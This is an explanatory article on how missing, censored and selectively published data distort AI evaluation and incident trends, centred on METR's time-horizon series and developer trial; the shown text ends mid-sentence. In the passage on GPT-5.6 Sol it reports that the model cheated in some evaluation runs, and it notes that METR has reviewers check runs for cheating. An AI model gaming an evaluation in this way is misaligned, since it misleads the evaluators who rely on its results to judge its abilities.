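# Missing and Discontinued Data in AI Evaluation and Incident Records

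## How missing data bends a trend

Researchers, companies and governments track the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), and the harm that comes from its use, largely through series of repeated measurements, such as each new model's score on a fixed test, the results of safety evaluations before releases, or the number of accidents each quarter. Most people read a series for its trend. The trend can be wrong even when every recorded value is right, because the missing values are seldom representative of the whole. Statisticians have long worked on this problem in surveys and medical trials, where people skip questions or drop out. In AI, the problem became hard to overlook in 2025 and 2026, when several widely used series stopped, became sparser or changed their rules.

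### Evaluation series and incident series

An evaluation series lists AI models' results on a test, with one value per model in order of release. The test is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers produce many of these values and publish them in launch posts and in system cards, the documents in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and safety tests at release. Independent organisations, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), produce others. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart of these estimates created much of the impression in early 2026 that AI progress was speeding up. Buyers also use test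 scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as guides for choosing and deploying models, and therefore as a marketing tool.

Most combinations of AI model and benchmark have no public score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores from launch posts, system cards, technical reports and leaderboards. In May 2026, their raw table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) contained scores. These were concentrated among popular models and popular benchmarks. Launch posts also include only a small fraction of the scores a developer produces, since researchers repeatedly run the same tests on unfinished versions of a model. A missing score is therefore normal and not suspicious by itself. Leaderboards are also incomplete. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of tests that no longer separate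 the best models, notes that many leaderboards are not updated regularly and may omit new models.

An incident series counts events in which an AI system did harm or came close to it. Regulators produce some of these counts. California, for example, requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions. Volunteers and international bodies keep broader databases, which draw mostly on news articles. Users of these counts want to know how incidents are changing over time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists analyzing and extrapolating past trends among the purposes of collecting incidents, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, compares an index of incidents with the growth of AI use. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 risk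 and safety professionals in government, industry and research, who consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe.

### Censoring, truncation and other gaps

In statistics, a value is censored when the analyst knows only that it lies beyond some limit. Stata's *Understanding truncation and censoring* (2016) gives the example of a study of nicotine on household furniture, in which the instrument could not detect levels below a certain point. When a household's level was too low to detect, the researchers still knew that they had sampled the household and that its level was under the limit. Similarly, if an AI model solves every task in a test whose longest task takes a human 16 hours, its entry should read "at least 16 hours". A test's ceiling is the level above which it can no longer tell systems apart.

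Truncation loses more information than censoring because a case beyond the limit leaves no record at all. For example, if a chatbot's bad advice does too little damage to make the news, a database built from news reports will have no entry for it. Analysts can count censored cases and use the limit as a bound on their values, but they do not know how many cases truncation has removed.

Discontinuation means that the publisher of a series stops it, for whatever reason. Lee observed that by April 2026 AI companies had stopped reporting MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a broad knowledge test that they used to cite at every launch. Under selective publication, the results exist, but which of them appear depends on what they show. For example, a developer might run thirty tests on a new model and publish only the twenty most flattering results. Statisticians would not call the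 other ten "censored", as a newspaper might, because no limit of the measuring instrument kept the developer from knowing the scores.

The record available to outsiders can differ from what happened. If the ten unprinted tests had appeared in every earlier system card, readers can see that the results are missing. If the tests were new, readers can't tell that anything was left out, so the effect is the same as truncation.

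### Rubin's three classes

Whether a gap bends the trend depends on the process that caused it. The standard classification of these processes goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst can ignore the process that makes data go missing and still draw correct inferences. This work led to three classes. In the notation below, R is the pattern of missing values, Y_obs is the observed data, and Y_mis is the missing values themselves.

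Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to any value, recorded or not: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R). *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that returns an empty answer because the tester exceeded a limit on requests. Such gaps make an estimate less precise but do not bias it.

Data are missing at random if the pattern of missing values depends only on recorded facts: P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis) = P(R | Y_obs). Despite the name, the pattern can be systematic. Suppose an evaluator with a small budget tests every model from large developers and a randomly chosen fifth of the models from small developers. Developer size is recorded, and the tested models from small developers represent the untested ones, so an analyst can remove the distortion by giving each tested model from a small developer five times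 the weight. Rubin showed that under this condition, together with a technical one about the parameters of the processes that generate the data and the missing values, likelihood and Bayesian methods can ignore why the values are missing.

Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. A developer that withholds bad results creates this kind of gap. A test with a ceiling also creates one, though unintentionally. For example, a test with a 16-hour ceiling can't measure a 32-hour model because 32 hours is above the ceiling.

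A blank alone doesn't show which class of missing data it belongs to. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* lists safety refusals as a cause of data missing completely at random, but also lists test items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as a case of data missing not at random. Either classification can be right, depending on whether the model would have got the refused questions wrong more often than the rest. This can't be checked from the refused questions because the model didn't answer them.

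Suppose 100 model releases, alike in everything on record about them, go through the same safety test. Developers publish 60 results, 54 passes and 6 failures, and withhold the other 40. If they published without regard to the outcome, the hidden results resemble the public ones, with 36 passes and 4 failures, and the true pass rate is 90%. If they published 90% of the passes and only 15% of the failures, there were 60 passes and 40 failures in all, and the true pass rate is 60%. Both accounts produce the same public record, so an analyst can't tell from that record which is true. Without further assumptions, the analyst can only give bounds, which are the lowest and highest values the pass rate could have across every possibility for the missing data. The lower bound is 54%, if every hidden result was a failure, and the upper bound is 94%, if every one was a pass.

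Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that the problem is general. Their construction starts from any fitted model in which data are missing not at random and splits it into three factors:

f(Y_obs, Y_mis, R) = f(R) × f(Y_obs | R) × f(Y_mis | Y_obs, R)

The factors f(R) and f(Y_obs | R) describe how often each pattern of blanks occurs and how the recorded values are distributed within it. Both can be tested against the data. The factor f(Y_mis | Y_obs, R) describes the missing values and rests only on the modeller's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with f(Y_mis | Y_obs), which does not depend on the pattern of blanks. The new model treats the data as missing at random. It fits the recorded data exactly as well as the old one and differs only in its predictions for the missing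 values.

Some partial checks are still possible despite this result. Analysts can test whether data are missing completely at random, as *Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data* (2017) explains. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that, under a definition of missing at random applied variable by variable, analysts can use a dataset with at least two partly recorded variables to refute the assumption that values are missing at random, but never to verify it. The test that Duan (2020) proposes in *Missing at Random or Not* can distinguish data that are missing at random from data that are not, but it needs an instrumental variable. This is roughly a recorded variable that affects only the process that produces the values or only the process that makes them missing. Analysts have to rely on knowledge of the subject to justify that restriction.

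Evaluators of AI have an advantage over people who run surveys, because an outsider can run a missing test and see the result as long as the model remains available. This doesn't work for incident records, since nobody can rerun a past accident.

### A capability series with a ceiling

A hypothetical developer releases a model every four months. The models' true time horizons double with each release, from 2 hours to 64, but the test cannot measure horizons above 16 hours.

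| Month | True horizon (hours) | Entry if the evaluator writes down the ceiling | Entry if the evaluator drops values above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 | none |
| 20 | 64 | 16 | none |

Analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithms of such values, because steady doubling forms a straight line on that scale. In base 2, the logarithms of the true values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The line rises by one unit, or one doubling, every four months.

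With the ceiling recorded for the last two entries, the base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The least-squares line through them rises by 11/17.5, or about 0.63, per four-month step, which gives a doubling time of 4/0.63, or about 6.4 months. Progress looks more than a third slower than it is, even though four of the six entries are exact. The error grows as the line is extended. At month 32 the fitted line is at about 88 hours, while the true series, if it keeps doubling, has reached 512.

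Dropping the last two values leaves 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fitted doubling time is the correct 4 months. But the fit no longer covers the last eight months. The four points would be the same whether progress stopped at month 12 or doubled in pace.

That slope is correct partly because the example assumes perfect measurements. Real measurements have error, and the error is large near a ceiling. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. Suppose the 32-hour model of month 16 has an unlucky run and measures 16 hours. It now stays in the series under the rule. The logarithms are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the doubling time is 5 months. If an equally lucky run had put the model at 64 hours, the evaluator would have dropped it. Because the rule keeps unlucky results and drops lucky ones, the trend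 flattens as it nears the ceiling.

It is better to enter the last two values as "at least 16 hours". Regression methods for censored data, such as the well-known Tobit model, accept these entries and fit the line that makes both the exact values and the lower limits most probable. On the invented figures, such a method gives 4 months. It still cannot show that the horizon reached 64 hours. The two limits rule out a fall below 16 hours, but any higher estimate depends on the assumption that the line continues.

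### An incident series with falling coverage

Incident counts go wrong by a different route. Coverage is the share of all relevant events that a series records, and it ties the record to the world by an identity:

recorded count = true count × coverage

In the next invented series, harm rises in every period while coverage shrinks.

| Period | True count | Coverage | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|
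| 1 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 150 | 30% | 45 |
| 3 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| 4 | 250 | 10% | 25 |

The same identity holds for growth factors, so a recorded count rises only while the true count grows faster than coverage falls. Between the first two periods, the true count grows by a factor of 1.5 and coverage falls to 0.75 of its earlier level. The product is about 1.13, so the recorded count rises slightly. From the first period to the last, the true count grows by a factor of 2.5, but coverage falls to 0.25 of its initial level. The product is 0.625, so the recorded count falls by more than a third.

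Low coverage therefore does not distort a trend as long as coverage stays constant. If the series had captured 10% of events throughout, it would have shown 10, 15, 20 and 25, which is far too low but has the right growth. Mengesha and colleagues treat the counts in public databases as a minimum for the true level of harm, and they compare one period with another because a stable bias cancels out of the comparison. But readers cannot tell from a recorded count of 25 whether coverage was stable, and the bias cancels out only if it was.

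An analyst who knows the coverage can divide the recorded count by it to get the true count. Usually, though, the coverage is known only as a range. If it was between 10% and 40% in each period, the first true count was between 100 and 400 and the last between 62.5 and 250. The true count could have risen by as much as a factor of 2.5 or fallen by as much as 84%, so the series does not establish even the direction of the trend.

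Small changes in reporting can shift coverage a lot, because an event must pass several stages before it is counted. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who reports it, after which a database must pick up the report and find the event within its scope. The shares that pass each stage multiply, so coverage is about 26% if 80% pass at each stage, but only about 12% if 70% do. Where a series draws on the press, coverage also changes with news interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects public attention to increase reports and growing familiarity with AI to reduce them, and offers only a suspicion that the underreporting heavily dominates.

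Reporting delays also lower coverage in the most recent months of a series. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents and found a mean delay of 170 days between an event and its appearance in the public record. With a lag this long, the latest months are always the least complete, so every edition of a count can seem to show a recent decline that later reports fill in.

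Even a perfect count of incidents would not measure how dangerous AI systems are, because the count equals the amount of use, which epidemiologists call exposure, times the harm per unit of use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the two for American users who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that such conversations grew from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, grew from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's numbers for ChatGPT to all other chatbots, but they show that incidents can rise while systems get safer.

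If coverage is zero, the recorded count is zero no matter how many incidents occur. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues call the earliest phase of a hazard "no evidenced occurrence" and warn against reading it as proof of safety.

### Difficulty and embarrassment

A publisher may stop a series because the measurement has become too hard or the results unwelcome. Lee gives figures for the difficulty. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, which puts the highest legitimate score near 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, so the differences between them could be noise. Harder tests cost more. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long a task takes a human, so timing a 160-hour task once would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find experienced programmers free for that many weeks.

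Omissions made to avoid embarrassment are harder to document. A developer whose new model does worse than the old one on a safety test has a reason to leave the test out, and an agency has a similar reason to omit an accident count that rises during its own programme. It is unclear how often this happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of model capability from benchmarks that developers are thought to optimise for with estimates from other benchmarks. The differences were not much larger than those between random halves of the data, so the paper found no statistically significant sign of gaming or strategic reporting. The comparison covered only capability scores, not safety tests or incident counts.

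A developer can have both technical and promotional reasons to drop a test, as with MMLU. When scores are stuck at 90%, the test no longer distinguishes one model from the next, which is a sound technical reason to drop it. Those scores are also no use in a launch post meant to show improvement. Similarly, a developer is less willing to pay for an expensive measurement when it expects a poor result. Noisy results are hard to interpret, but a publisher may find that objection more persuasive when the result is bad.

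A gap can distort a trend even when the reason for it is innocent. A ceiling and a reluctant publisher both leave data missing not at random, but the ceiling tends to hide the strongest results, while the publisher tends to withhold the weakest. When both affect the same series, the remaining trend may be too steep or too flat, depending on which kind of gap grew faster.

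## METR's time horizon: a test that ran out of hard tasks

In 2026, METR could no longer put an upper limit on its time-horizon estimates for the best AI models, because models had improved until they could solve most of the longest tasks in its test. This follows from how METR calculates a horizon.

### From task results to a horizon

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check. METR works out how long each task takes a human expert. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of 2 and 8 hours average to 4. Where no reliable times exist, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

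METR then gives an AI model a set of software tools and runs it six independent times on every task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes the series, the whole process takes one to two weeks or more, partly because human reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated.

The results go into a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the length of a task to the chance of success:

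p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. It picks the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

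A horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's March 2026 analysis of its own method put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at just under 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. Together, these values imply a β of about 0.6, which gives the model a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task. The suite contained no task longer than that, so the results cover only the upper part of the S-curve, and the rest is extrapolated from the formula.

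### How the upper limit disappears

METR needs easy tasks that a model solves and hard tasks that it fails because, as Lee explains, the two bracket the model's ability. Failures on long tasks set the upper limit, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more.

Suppose a model attempts five 20-hour tasks once each and solves them all. With β at 0.6, a model with a 20-hour horizon would do this 3% of the time. The probability rises to 8% for a horizon of 40 hours, 33% for 200 hours and 74% for 2,000 hours. A longer horizon always fits the five successes better, so these tasks give no best estimate. A failure or two would give one, but it would depend on just one or two tasks.

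In January, METR enlarged its task suite, raising the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The added long tasks helped reduce the uncertainty in its estimates. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times that. On the new suite, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper end was 2.3 times that. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

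When a model fails too few long tasks to constrain the fitted curve, its results on short tasks start to affect its time horizon. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allows a steeper curve. The same change had no large effect on the horizons of weaker models, which fail enough long tasks to constrain the curve.

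### The values of 2026

METR added Opus 4.6 to the series on 20 February 2026. The news site Aigazine reported the first estimate as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old procedure included a regularization penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction cut recent estimates by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped to 11 hours 59 minutes.

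METR then tried other reasonable choices, and most of them lowered the figure further. With only the private tasks, which developers cannot have trained on, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Fitting other curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%. A version that used one slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

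Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans also affect the estimates. METR found that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates time horizons near the top of the test's range. METR's rough correction for this lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, with wide uncertainty.

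At least one correction lengthens the horizons instead. METR's average task times leave out people who failed. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six, so a failed attempt is a censored time, and dropping it makes the task look too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed attempts and got horizons 28–47% longer. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of this analysis. An error that lengthens all horizons by the same factor does not change the doubling time. METR may also have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

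The next frontier model was too capable for such corrections to help. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The interval's upper end is lower than that of the weaker Opus 4.6, which is 66 hours. METR builds its intervals by randomly resampling its existing tasks and runs, so they cannot reflect how a model would do on tasks that the suite lacks. The 55-hour figure should therefore not be read as a limit on what Mythos Preview can do.

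In June METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some of its runs. The estimate is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out and over 270 hours if their scores are accepted. The lowest and highest figures work as bounds. Leaving the runs out treats them as missing at random. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the missing runs would mostly have been honest failures, and the 71-hour estimate is too long. The 270-hour figure is at least nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it is an extrapolation from the fitted curve.

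### A publication rule that selects

METR says it publishes any "time horizon estimate that we can stand behind" once a model is public. It also warns readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable models, because its capacity is limited and it may skip releases. In the summer of 2026, its page listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon, with no separate reason for each. In August, the list of updates still ended with Mythos Preview on 8 May and did not include GPT-5.6 Sol.

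The rule protects readers from numbers that mean little, but whether METR can stand behind an estimate depends partly on how high the estimate is. A 4-hour horizon can be estimated firmly because the test has many tasks both shorter and longer than that, but it has no tasks longer than 60 hours. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude the strongest models because they are strong, so the data would be missing not at random. A model that cheats often is also more likely to be left out, whatever its ability.

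METR reduced the effect by including Mythos Preview with a warning and by giving three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The list of models without a value also helps, because it shows which models are missing from data that would otherwise be truncated.

Because its capacity is limited, METR also selects which models to test, giving priority to evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI. When it moved to the larger suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical commentary, claims that METR adds a model only if it is likely to push the frontier. METR's log contradicts the strong form of this claim, since it includes gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models. Leaving out weak models does little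 harm to a trend meant to follow the best model at each date, provided METR guesses correctly which models are weak.

### The update of 20 November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's next round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The evaluations covered public models and focused on abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks.

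METR can therefore measure longer time horizons than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, this is well beyond the 16 hours above which METR distrusted the old suite. Measurements in the new range are less reliable, though, because most of the human times are estimates. In March, METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, which is somewhat worse than a single timed attempt.

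Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra followed about seven months later. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, 12 hours would grow to about 46 in that time, close to a work week. This agreement is only limited evidence that the old and new values follow one trend, because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Across that range, the same growth leads to anything from 19 to about 250 hours.

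Changing the tasks can also change the measured trend by itself, as it did in January. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one, although the models were mostly the same. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It could detect the shift because it had run 14 models on both suites. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it kept their old values and fitted one line through the old and new estimates together. The resulting doubling time for 2019–2025 was about 196 days, the same as before.

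The November values need the same treatment. If enough models have taken both suites, an analyst can link the series by estimating how much the change of tasks moved their horizons. Otherwise, November 2026 is a series break, and part of any jump from 12 hours to 40 may come from the change of tasks. For the same reason, the new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down. METR's January estimates were 89 days for the period since 2024 and 131 days for the period since 2023, but they used different tasks and came before the March correction.

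### Fitting a trend to "at least 16 hours"

The Tobit model, which takes its name from the economist James Tobin, can use the entry for Mythos Preview as a lower limit. Let yᵢ be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon of AI model i and tᵢ its release date. The trend is a straight line with random scatter:

yᵢ = a + b tᵢ + eᵢ

The scatter eᵢ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the doubling time is 1/b. To find a, b and s, the analyst maximises the likelihood, which is the product of one term for each AI model. An exact value contributes the density of the normal distribution at that value:

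(1/s) φ((yᵢ − a − b tᵢ)/s)

A lower limit c contributes the probability that the horizon exceeds it:

1 − Φ((c − a − b tᵢ)/s)

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative probability. For "at least 16 hours", c is 4, because 16 is 2 to the fourth power. If s is half a doubling, the second formula gives these values:

| Horizon on the trend line at the release date | Probability of a horizon above 16 hours |
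|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 98% |
| 64 hours | over 99.9% |

A line that passes through 8 hours fits the censored entry poorly, so the method rejects it unless the exact values strongly support it. Lines through 32 and 64 hours fit almost equally well. The entry can therefore be evidence against a slowdown, but it provides almost no evidence about an acceleration. Above the ceiling, the estimate depends on the assumption of a straight line, so it would largely miss a speed-up that began just as models passed 16 hours.

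METR has some evidence for the straight line, because steady exponential growth fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and early 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. But nearly all of that evidence comes from below the ceiling, where the assumption isn't needed. The method also assumes that the scatter around the line is equally large at all dates, but METR's measurement error grows as models approach the ceiling.

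METR's ceiling is less sharp than the Tobit model requires. METR warns that estimates become unreliable at 16 hours, and the interval for Mythos Preview begins at 8.5 hours, so 16 hours is not a certain minimum. An analyst with the task results can avoid this problem by using the whole likelihood from each AI model's logistic curve instead of a single number. This likelihood has a clear peak for a model with a 4-hour horizon, but for one that solves nearly every task, it rises and then stays almost flat. Such a model affects the trend much as a censored value would, but with a gradual limit instead of a sharp one. METR publishes data from its runs, so outsiders can try this.

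*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* fills a similar gap with assumed results. It uses 37 benchmarks to estimate a horizon for answers that a model gives without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the usual curve fit poorly. The analysis therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with human completion times of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score 0% on each. This restores an upper limit, but one that depends on the assumed scores.

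### Clean tasks and real work

A ceiling makes the best models look weaker than they are, but success on METR's clean tasks overstates what a model can do in a job. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that METR's original paper listed several systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. For instance, a program can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or judgements of value, and none of the tasks involves working with other agents. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

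METR has tested part of this objection. Its *Research Update* (2025) gave an AI agent real issues from large open-source software projects, and the agent did much worse on a fuller assessment of its work than on automatic scoring. In the November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall at Epoch AI, a research institute. None of the six models she tested on the institute's own work tasks met the standard it expects of an employee.

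In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam estimates the gap from data that OpenAI and Google published on how often their agents succeed at the companies' own work. At 80% success, he calculates a horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

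Two features of this comparison enlarge the gap. First, METR's human times are for someone new to a project. A specialist who knows the work can be much faster, by up to ten times according to Naam, though even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. Second, the long horizons are estimates from a general capability index, because METR's suite could no longer measure the newest models. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview, an older model, had an 80% horizon of 4 hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

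More seriously, Naam claims that the gap is widening. If clean tasks overstated ability by a constant factor, METR's series would have the wrong level but the right doubling time, just as an incident count with constant coverage still shows the right trend. METR reports similar exponential growth in other domains, at different levels, which supports a roughly constant factor. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

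OpenAI's success rates suggest that the answer depends on the threshold. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of these tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two rates puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. On these curves, agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones. These figures are rough because the data begin at two-hour tasks, and both 80% horizons and the March 50% horizon are shorter than that.

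OpenAI's series has its own selection problem because it covers the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder tasks, so the success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, but using a fixed set also produced the ceiling.

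## METR's developer trial: participants who would not work without AI

METR has timed software developers doing real work with and without AI tools. Its first trial, in early 2025, found that AI slowed them down. In the follow-up, many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and in February 2026 METR announced that it was changing the trial's design.

### The first trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks were bug fixes, new features and other real work on large open-source projects, and took two hours on average. The developers had contributed to their project for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

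Each developer first listed tasks and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, developers could choose any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards they reported how long they had worked. METR fitted this equation to the results:

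log T = α + β A + δ log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The change in time due to AI is exp(β) − 1. Including F corrects for differences in task difficulty. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be slightly harder. After the correction, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

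Becker and colleagues already saw that people who rely heavily on AI might refuse to take part, because they would lose it on half their tasks. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another such study for that reason. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had committed to, seven without AI and six with it. This had little effect on the result, since those who finished everything showed a similar slowdown of 21%.

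### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones from a more varied set of projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour, compared with $150 in the first trial. During 2025, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out multi-step programming work, became more common among open-source developers.

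Becker, Rush and colleagues published the raw results, and their reasons for distrusting them, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (24 February 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

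Both intervals from the follow-up include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. The change from +19% to −18% compares 16 people with the 10 of them who came back, so the second figure leaves out anyone who stayed away because they now depended on AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) in a survey that they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR gives no figure for how much work they withheld. Recruitment had also become harder because more developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR concludes that its raw estimate is probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. It thinks the selection affects only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority probably includes the most active users of AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial's method "now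 unreliable".

METR thinks developers withheld more tasks mainly because they expected more from AI, though it says the lower pay probably contributed. The trial can't separate the two causes, because the tools and the pay changed at the same time. Agents also made the timing less reliable. Developers often work on something else while they wait for an agent, so it is unclear how many hours belong to each task.

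### Why random assignment does not help

One developer in the follow-up described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The developer has to choose which tasks to submit before knowing whether AI will be allowed, and leaves these out because they might be assigned to "no AI". METR randomly assigns only submitted tasks, so these enter neither the AI group nor the no-AI group.

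The two groups are still alike on average, and comparing them gives a fair estimate for the tasks they contain. But both groups lack the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. If q is the share of tasks that developers submit, the average saving over all their tasks is:

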